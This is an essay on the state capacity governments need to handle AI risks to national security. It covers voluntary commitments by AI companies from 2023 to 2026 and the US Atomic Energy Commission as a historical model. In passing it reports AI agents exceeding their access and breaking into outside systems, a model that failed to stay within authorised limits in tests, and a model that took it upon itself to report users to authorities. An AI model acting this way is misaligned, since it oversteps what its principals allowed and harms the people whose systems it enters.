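# What governments need in order to act on AI risks to national security

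## The risks, the case for government action and what state capacity means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most come from a handful of companies, known as frontier developers. In the United States the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Private control is unusual for a technology with military uses. American government laboratories led the development of nuclear technology, and a Pentagon research agency paid for the early internet, but private money funded modern AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 74 percent and says almost 94 percent of that share is privately owned. The report calls the result "a public problem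 in private hands" because the government has the duty to protect the country, but the companies have most of the technical knowledge.

Ordinary regulators and courts handle many harms from AI, such as biased hiring tools. An AI risk reaches the national security level if it could cause mass casualties, disable critical infrastructure or shift military power, or if it involves hostile states. Four such risks recur in the policy debate: automated cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, theft of models and loss of control over AI agents. None of the incidents below did damage on the scale in this definition, but they show how such damage could happen.

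### Four risks, with an example of each

AI may lower the skill needed to carry out cyberattacks and help attackers find software flaws faster. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a user with little technical skill had used its model Claude to write malware that normally takes an expert. Egan and colleagues list this case among their warning signs. AI systems have since found vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs a large part of the web, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), a bdnews24 report. In October 2026 government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline after researchers disclosed critical PHP flaws.

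The clearest example of biological misuse comes from a defensive experiment. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that openly available AI tools for protein design could redraw controlled toxins such as ricin so that the software no longer recognised them. Microsoft worked with industry and government on patches, but Egan and colleagues note that some were still incomplete a month later. They also cite a written test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, on which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists. A high score on this test does not show that the model could help someone produce a working weapon.

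Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A thief who copies them gets the product of an enormous investment, and no one can take the copy back. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that the most advanced American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could quickly adapt them to its own ends. The nearest criminal cases concern trade secrets. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Stolen weights would be worse, because the thief would have a finished system rather than just the plans for one.

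Loss of control means that an AI system does serious harm that nobody asked for. An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out tasks by itself using a browser, code and files. In June 2026, an agent from the US company OpenAI got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files. No attacker had directed it; it exceeded its permitted access while doing a research task. Investigators found no breach of confidential patient data, but UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until September, about three months later.

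### What state capacity means

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. A parliament can pass a strict law and leave no one to enforce it. An agency can employ excellent engineers who have no right to see the model they worry about. Four questions pick out these different failures, and they apply to a wartime laboratory as well as to an AI company:

- Who in government understood the technology? It matters too whether the people who decided ever heard from the people who understood.
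- How many staff were there? One brilliant adviser cannot test ten models at once.
- What did the law allow? Legal authority here means a legal power to demand information, test a model, order or forbid an action, or impose a penalty.
- How fast did the state move, compared with the technology or the emergency?

Egan and colleagues instead identify three capacities. Situational awareness is the ability to detect, analyse and understand new AI capabilities and risks. Policy agility is the ability to adjust rules and other policy tools quickly when the risks change. Incident response is the ability to contain a serious AI incident, manage its effects and learn from it. Each capacity supports the others. For example, monitoring the technology helps a government decide which rules to update, and experience with incidents helps it decide what to monitor.

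Their three capacities describe what a government must be able to do, and the four questions cover what it needs to have to do it. Awareness requires expertise, staff and a way to get information from companies. Agility depends mostly on legal authority and speed. Incident response requires all of these at once, under pressure. The match is imperfect, because a government can have expertise and staff and still lack awareness. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 concluded that the government had already held the intelligence it needed to anticipate them, but in separate agencies that did not combine it.

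The two schemes also treat legal authority differently. Egan and colleagues want the government to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing "in case voluntary mechanisms prove inadequate", so compulsion is a fallback for them. Asking about the law in every case treats it as a possible point of failure from the start. But the CNAS scheme has the advantage of counting learning from past incidents as part of capacity. Asking four questions about one episode at a time can miss whether a government learned from the last one.

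Egan and colleagues note that an American federal regulation typically takes two to three years from proposal to final form, while the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, took slightly over a week from the start of negotiations to the president's signature. They also note that the length of software task that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between President Trump's AI order of January 2025 and the action plan it commissioned. The American government can therefore act fast, but its ordinary procedures are slow, and it passed the CARES Act when a disaster was already under way.

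### The argument for government action

People outside think tanks also argue that companies cannot manage these risks alone. In November 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House that the country could not "rely on individual companies to solve a problem that spans the entire digital economy". Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, make the same argument about security inside the companies, which they call a national security responsibility and "not a private business decision". But government action can mean anything from a phone line between agencies and companies to a licensing law, and the reasons for acting do not all justify the same degree of intervention.

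If an AI model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will be people who never used the product and had no say in how carefully its developer tested it. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. The developer could lose its customers, its reputation and perhaps the whole company, but it cannot lose more than the company is worth, and the damage may exceed that. A developer that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend less on prevention than the public would want. This supports some government role, but it does not by itself justify binding rules for AI developers, because a state can also reduce the damage by hardening power grids or expanding biodefence. Egan and colleagues expect many of the most important responses to lie outside AI.

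A developer that spends money on extra safeguards or delays a release to be more careful loses customers to rivals that do neither. Developers can also face criticism or legal risk for testing their models and disclosing the results. Anthropic published safety tests of its Claude Opus 4 in which the model, when the prompt encouraged initiative, often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or to journalists. The company drew criticism after publishing the results, and later tests found similar behaviour in several other leading models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to liability and regulation.

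This argument from competition is the one that supports binding law. Keeping a voluntary commitment, a promise that no law enforces, can put a company at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. A rule that covers every competitor removes that disadvantage. The strength of the argument depends on how well companies have kept their promises, and their record is uneven. The argument also applies only to domestic competition, since a national law does not slow a foreign rival.

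Governments also know things that companies do not, and much of it is secret. Intelligence agencies know which foreign services are trying to get into which networks, and weapons laboratories know which pieces of information a bomb-maker lacks. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of the American nuclear stockpile, to assess its models for nuclear risks. A company could not run that assessment alone. CSET points out that some intelligence is too sensitive to share even with a friendly company, because it would reveal sources or methods, though agencies can still pass on what they have learned about guarding facilities. This is a strong case for government involvement but a weak one for compulsion, since no law required the nuclear partnership.

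Finally, only a state can compel, punish or make treaties. The experience of the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American panel of officials and industry experts set up to investigate major hacks, shows why binding law matters. The board investigated how Chinese state-backed hackers read US government email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, and publicly blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at the company. But when it turned to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into telecommunications networks, companies grew reluctant to share information and the board had no subpoena power to make them. Egan and colleagues conclude that an equivalent board for AI should have that power.

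Diplomacy needs a government but no new duties on companies at home. After Chernobyl, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention on mutual help in nuclear accidents, and American controls on advanced chips depend on cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan. For diplomacy, a state needs the power to restrain its companies only if it promises another state that they will hold back.

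Much of the disagreement among people who favour government action depends on which of these arguments they find convincing. CSET relies mostly on the argument about what governments know, so it proposes light measures. It wants governments to share threat intelligence and help write best practices, much of it under existing law, with legislation on transparency where companies do not disclose enough. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) call for mandatory reporting soon and outside audits after that, but few limits yet on what companies may build. They argue that reporting places almost no burden on companies. By their estimate, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed but never completed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

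### The case against a larger state role

No one in this debate denies that the people who build AI models understand them best. Writers such as Adam Thierer argue from this for "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and otherwise encourages voluntary standards. Dean Ball, a former White House technology official, argues that AI governance should rely on private bodies at least as much as on government, because private overseers can change their methods quickly and draw on the developers' own staff and tools. Winter and Bullock think Ball is probably right about the balance, but they point out that his scheme, like a similar one from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, still requires a competent public office to license the private overseers and revoke the licenses of bad ones. Developers' greater knowledge is therefore a reason to limit what a government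 does itself, but the government still needs officials who can tell good work from bad.

A second worry is that rules written early will be wrong and stay in force. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping, was out of date almost as soon as it passed, because people began to copy music on personal computers. California's AI bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, so it somewhat understates the cost of the model, but the threshold would still have looked outdated within a year, and only a new bill could have changed it.

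Critics of regulation also cite Europe, whose share of notable AI models fell from just under a fifth in 2021 to about 5 percent in 2024. Egan and colleagues present this as a warning, though they grant that regulation alone does not determine who is competitive. The fall is weak evidence against AI rules in particular, because the EU's AI Act took effect only in August 2024, too late to explain most of it.

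Sceptics and supporters of government action can both cite nuclear power. Winter and Bullock count it among the sceptics' best examples, because regulation helped make reactors too expensive, and the dirtier plants that ran in their place have probably killed hundreds of thousands of people through air pollution. Egan and colleagues instead blame fear after accidents. Three Mile Island killed no one, yet after it and Chernobyl, American approvals of new reactors stopped for more than 30 years. On their reading, a government that prevents such accidents protects the industry. Both explanations can be true, and together they suggest that the worst time for a government to write rules is just after a disaster it had not prepared for.

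Winter and Bullock reach roughly this conclusion. They recommend that governments hold off on heavy rules for now and spend freely on people, information and flexible legal powers, because these take years to build and governments can't buy them in a crisis. Their case rests on the premise that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may well arrive within ten years. Readers who find that far-fetched will find the spending hard to justify.

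It also faces the objection that a government may misuse whatever capacity it has. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that broad overregulation "increases the danger that these tools will be used for tyranny and conquest". Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the risk of abuse. They cite the early 2026 dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which, in their view, the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against a domestic company over its lawful position in a contract negotiation. But they add that one might want the government to have those powers in a real emergency. Their main safeguard is oversight by Congress and the White House, which would do little to help if the White House itself were misusing the power.

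Capture is the opposite failure, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it watches. The structure of American AI testing makes it more likely. CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, had no power to demand access to models when Egan and colleagues wrote, and they say its success depends on good relations with the developers. That dependence gives an evaluator a reason to avoid antagonising the companies. Legal authority to compel access would reduce the dependence, but an agency with that authority may still hire from the companies and learn most of what it knows from them.

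The last objection comes from people who want stricter standards for AI and distrust the language of national security. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take their model from the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr. He proposed that a nuclear plant should expose a person to a risk of death of at most about one in 10,000 a year, and that designers should aim for one in 100 million. Engineers estimated the risk, and democratic institutions decided how much was acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West find no publicly agreed limit for AI. Without one, they argue, AI companies and AI safety organisations set the tolerances themselves and excuse low standards by pointing to a race with China. They say officials who accept this reasoning then rush unreliable systems into weapons and infrastructure, where an adversary can exploit the faults.

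Khlaaf and Myers West want public institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable, which takes more capacity than most governments now have. They object to a security establishment that wants the technology for itself, and the CNAS report gives them some grounds for concern. One of its reasons for government involvement is that officials need to see new capabilities early so that the armed forces can use them quickly. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded leading AI companies $200 million contracts. A government that is waiting to use a model has a reason to hope the model passes safety tests, and outsiders will struggle to check those tests if they rely on classified data.

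## Voluntary commitments by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers have made three sets of public promises to governments: to the White House in July 2023, to Britain and South Korea in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Most of them have also published their own safety rules. If companies keep expensive promises while their rivals advance faster, competition is a weaker argument for binding law.

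### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the eight commitments listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Signatories agreed to red-team their models, which means having staff and outsiders attack a model in search of dangerous behaviour. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, and whether it could copy itself. Signatories also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish a report on each significant new model. The other commitments covered information sharing, labels for AI-generated media, research on bias and privacy, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer.

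Some of the commitments were specific. To protect weights, a company had to restrict access to people whose jobs required it and set up a programme to detect disloyal insiders. Others were so loose that almost any company could claim to comply. Signatories would "work toward" sharing information with governments and "commit generally" to protecting children. The commitments that mentioned particular models also applied at first only to models more powerful than any yet released, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

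No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The White House appointed no inspector and asked for no progress reports, and the only regular evidence came from the companies' reports on new models. The Biden administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

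No such federal law existed when Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises under the new president. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place, though no one in government had an obvious interest in them.

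### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues produced the most thorough check on the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 companies on them. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

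The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. They were also the only two that red-teamed for every danger on the White House's list.

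Securing model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, which the study gives as 17 percent in its summary and 23 percent in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has zero in the text and full marks in the table. It does not affect the scores of the frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 67 percent, Google 33 percent and Meta zero. Of these four, only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect insider threats.

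These numbers measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Companies never promised to describe their security in public, and a detailed description might help a thief. Several signatories also barely develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. The rubric was generous on the commitment to label AI-generated media, where scores averaged 92 percent, largely because companies that make no such media got the points automatically. The study doesn't establish whether Meta's weights were safe at the end of 2024, about 17 months after the company promised to protect them, but it does show that neither the public nor officials relying on public documents could have known.

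A good score also does not necessarily mean that the pledge changed anything. Companies might have tested their models anyway, to avoid embarrassment or to sell to cautious customers. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which companies also do to advertise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish, within six months, a report on what they did for each commitment and what they would not have done without it.

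### Seoul and the companies' own safety frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations each promised to define the point at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below that point. According to the copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, if no safeguard could keep the risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). These commitments would have been expensive to carry out.

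The companies set these thresholds themselves. They were to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate" and, also as appropriate, to share details with them that were too sensitive to publish. No government gained a right to see a model or to overrule a company's judgement that a model was still below the company's threshold. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment but said in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

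The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives a rough idea of which companies followed through. It covers 12 published frameworks, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. It includes none from IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai or the Technology Innovation Institute. The British government had singled out the last two, from China and the United Arab Emirates, to show the agreement's geographic reach.

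A typical framework is a set of if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must strengthen the security of the model's weights and add stronger filters before releasing it. These rules improve on the 2023 commitments because the company writes down in advance what it will do, and outsiders can later check whether it did.

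Voluntary safety frameworks only work if their rules are precise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate", and did not say who would make the final decision. Most described research they hoped to do on loss of control, but no safeguards they already had. Only Anthropic documented a position resembling a chief risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies gave their internal auditors no role.

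These low scores partly reflect a strict standard. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a young field may naturally score badly. They also graded what companies had written, and a company may do more than it writes. But they calculated that a company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would score 51 percent, so most of the companies could have promised far more without inventing new practices.

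In some places, the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Companies can also use their frameworks to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. These laws help with enforcement, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer a framework that is hard to violate.

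### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without a clear explanation. The most important change came after their study. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around published plans for future safeguards and regular reports on risk.

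There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful company stops development while less careful ones continue, the dangerous model still gets built, and the careful company loses its influence over how people use it. A pledge that a company would break under pressure also misleads the public, which is arguably better off without it.

But the exception applies in most cases where the pledge would have mattered. Frontier developers are rarely far ahead of one another, and companies are most tempted to skip safeguards when the race is close. CSET had foreseen this pressure, including from Chinese competitors, and wanted CAISI to publish guidance for companies facing it.

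It is unclear whether Anthropic broke the commitment it made to governments at Seoul. The commitment appears to rule out developing a model despite inadequate safeguards, but it also allows signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided that they explain why in public. A signatory can therefore abandon the main content of the commitment without violating it. No official had the power to object when Anthropic, the company with the highest-scoring framework in the industry, changed its approach. I think this is the best single piece of evidence for the argument from competition.

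### The pauses of summer 2026

A few months later, both leading companies stopped some of their work, though no law required it. After its agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

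In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

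These decisions cost the companies money in a close race, and they are evidence against the view that competition always overrides caution. The shelved release is the strongest evidence, since OpenAI acted on its own test results before customers had the model. The training pauses are weaker evidence because they came after agents had already got into other organisations' systems, when the companies had reputations to protect and new laws to fear. Each company also chose what to stop, for how long, and what would count as safe enough to restart, and outsiders had to rely on its own account of all this.

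Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial remedy on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company and observe its safety practices directly. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could see much that published documents leave out. Their ability to act on it would depend on who chose them, whether they could publish findings the company disliked, and whether the company could remove them. Amodei's other two steps were coordination across the industry and between countries, so he evidently did not expect companies to slow down enough on their own.

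### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

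This fills some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found, especially the lack of auditors. But the four layers include no risk threshold and no promise to stop, which were the core of the Seoul commitments. Trump called the Accord morally binding. It creates no regulatory requirements, although its text states that Congress or regulators may one day turn the measures into law.

The auditors are the Accord's main improvement, but Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it names no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines. Public companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law sets the standards for those audits, and a federal oversight board has inspected the auditors since the Enron scandal. The Accord has no equivalent. By November the administration had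 not said how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. CAISI, the obvious candidate to monitor them, had $10 million a year and no permanent leader.

After officials met the signatories on December 3, the White House issued a statement that added deadlines, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and by the same day the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, which makes this commitment easier to verify than most of those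 from 2023. It is harder for outsiders to see whether the auditor finds anything and what happens then.

### Self-policing in the nuclear industry

Self-policing has worked in at least one dangerous American industry. Electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island, after a presidential commission urged the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence. Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Teams of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities visit each plant roughly every two years, watch the operators at work and grade what they find. INPO does not publish the grades, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

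*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), the standard study of INPO, explains why the utilities cooperated. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so one company's badly run reactor threatened all the others. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply over the following decade. INPO deserves some of the credit, but federal regulators also tightened their rules in those years, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

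Peer pressure alone achieved little at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania whose management INPO criticised for years. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly condemned the company's leadership, and its top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends on the regulator, because utilities listen to their peers partly to avoid a government order. INPO also drew on skills the state had paid for. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine, and many of its staff had trained in the Navy's nuclear programme.

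AI companies lack a regulator, and they also lack other conditions that helped American nuclear utilities inspect each other. Utilities in the 1980s were mostly regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would help steal its customers. OpenAI would reveal valuable information to a competitor if it let Anthropic's engineers watch a training run. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also knew what a well-run reactor looked like, whereas AI developers still disagree about how to test for some of the most important dangers. AI companies may increasingly recognize that one company's failure can hurt them all, since the incidents of 2026 damaged the whole industry's reputation. But a company that believes it can win the AI race has less reason to see its fate as shared than a utility did in 1980.

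### Proposals for an AI self-regulatory organisation

The administration may try something similar anyway. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force in charge of carrying out the Accord and may allow the companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

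The term covers very different bodies. FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, is a private organisation, but federal law requires most brokers to join. It can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A group in which AI companies agree on best practices and can leave at any time would be much weaker. The Accord already provides for something close to such a group, since its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

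Neither xAI nor Nvidia belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which might seem the natural host for an AI version of INPO, when Wang and colleagues scored the companies. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill raised another difficulty with using an existing industry group. It wanted the oil industry to create a safety institute like INPO, but outside the American Petroleum Institute, because that body was also the industry's main lobbyist. The commission also saw self-policing as a supplement to government oversight and recommended stronger regulators alongside it. A similar arrangement for AI would need a public agency that could suspend a model when the companies' own inspectors had failed to persuade its developer to act. The agency would also need enough technical staff to recognise when this had happened.

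## Atomic energy in the United States, 1942 to 1974

The United States has had a public agency with this kind of technical depth before. From 1947 to 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the country's bomb material, paid for much of its nuclear research and, in its later years, decided who could build a reactor. It inherited most of this capacity from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

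### The Manhattan Project

The government was slow to fund work on an atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb possible. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which at first approved $6,000 for experiments. Large sums followed only after October 1941, when Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's wartime research office, told Roosevelt that British scientists believed a bomb would work. Physicists had seen the danger for two years by then, but had lacked a senior official who understood them and could get them money.

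In 1942 the Army took over the atomic bomb project, and in September it gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineering officer who had supervised the construction of the Pentagon. Within days Groves had secured the highest priority for scarce wartime supplies and more than a thousand tons of rich Congolese uranium ore, which its owner had shipped to a warehouse in New York. His teams tested the first bomb in July 1945, less than three years after his appointment.

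Groves hired most of his workforce through contractors. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the design of the bomb. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 130,000 people, most of them in construction and in the plants, and by the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion. More than nine-tenths of that went on producing fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Because producing the material was so much more expensive than designing the weapons, the government could control the bomb within its borders by controlling the plants.

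The war removed most legal obstacles to the Manhattan Project. In December 1941 Congress let the president waive the usual rules on contracts. Officials hid the project's spending inside the Army's budget, and almost none of the members of Congress who voted for the money knew its purpose. The project is therefore a poor guide to how fast a democracy can build capacity in peacetime, when legislators ask what the money is for.

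### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, many Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say over atomic research. Congress instead created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed on August 1, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Five full-time commissioners would run the AEC. The president appointed them, the Senate confirmed them, and they could hold no other job. The armed forces got a liaison committee, and the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy could take a dispute with the commission to the president.

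The central provision gave the commission ownership of all fissile material in the country and compensated previous owners. Only the commission could own a plant capable of making enough for a bomb within a reasonable time, though universities and companies could run smaller facilities for research. Anyone who transferred uranium or thorium after it was mined needed a licence, and the commission could demand reports on who held these materials. It did not have to track trivial quantities, and it could not require reports that would discourage prospectors.

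To enforce the law, the commissioners could inspect work, compel witnesses to testify and ask a court to stop someone who was about to break it. Making fissile material without permission carried up to five years in prison. The penalty could be death if the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended it.

Congress went further still with information. Under the 1946 Act, all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power was "restricted data" unless the commission decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because, unlike an ordinary government document, it is secret without an official deciding to classify it. If a physicist with no government contract had worked out a bomb design in her own notebook, the design would have been restricted data immediately. Passing it on would have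 been a crime if she meant to harm the United States or help another country, or had reason to believe that someone would use it that way. Anyone who invented something useful for atomic weapons also had to describe it to the commission, normally within 60 days, unless they had applied for a patent. They could not keep a patent on its use in weapons.

These rules came too late to protect the most valuable secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The Act also ended most exchange of atomic information with Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped build the American bomb, and the British had to develop their own bomb.

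Congress wrote the 1946 Act expecting to revise it, which bears on critics' worry that early regulation will fix mistakes into law. It acknowledged that it could not predict the effects of civilian atomic energy and that any law on it would need "revision from time to time". To learn when revision was due, Congress required the commission to report twice a year and recommend further legislation. It also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, which could hire its own experts and had the right to know what the commission was doing. Congress replaced the Act after only eight years, but the new law created a conflict that took 20 years to resolve.

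### How the commission kept its experts

The Atomic Energy Commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer, and only one of the five original commissioners was a physicist. They relied on a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians for scientific judgement, and it had to meet at least four times a year. Oppenheimer was the committee's first chairman, and its members included Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor. Because members served part-time, the government could consult people who would never have taken a permanent job in Washington.

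The advisers had access, but their advice did not always prevail. In October 1949 the committee opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and three months later Truman ordered the work to proceed. That is how expert advice should work in a democracy, since an elected official decided after hearing from people who understood the subject. Oppenheimer's treatment in 1954 is harder to defend. The AEC withdrew his security clearance after a hearing in which the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The security rules that protected the commission's secrets also let it exclude its best-known adviser, and other scientists could see the risk in disagreeing.

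Contractors employed most of the Atomic Energy Commission's technical staff. In May 1957, the commission had 6,647 federal employees and its contractors had 111,999, or about 17 for every federal employee (Atomic Energy Commission, 1957). Nearly 40,000 of the contractor employees worked in research and development. The government owned the buildings and equipment at the national laboratories, while a university or company employed the scientists and did not have to follow the civil-service pay scale. The commission could also hire its own staff outside civil-service rules when it considered this necessary. Some of the demand for laboratories came from scientists. According to the National Academies, the commission founded Brookhaven, on Long Island, after Columbia, Harvard, MIT and other universities asked for a major atomic laboratory in the Northeast.

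This arrangement depended on contractors that could leave or grow too independent. *Atomic Shield* (1972), Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission's early years, presents the Clinton laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as one of the first problems. The chemical company Monsanto withdrew as the laboratory's operator in 1947. Congress had required contractors who made fissile material to accept frequent inspections by commission employees. But officials at times had to ask the contractor's permission to visit Savannah River, a South Carolina plant that made material for bombs, according to *Foreign Affairs*, a National Archives paper on Cold War records.

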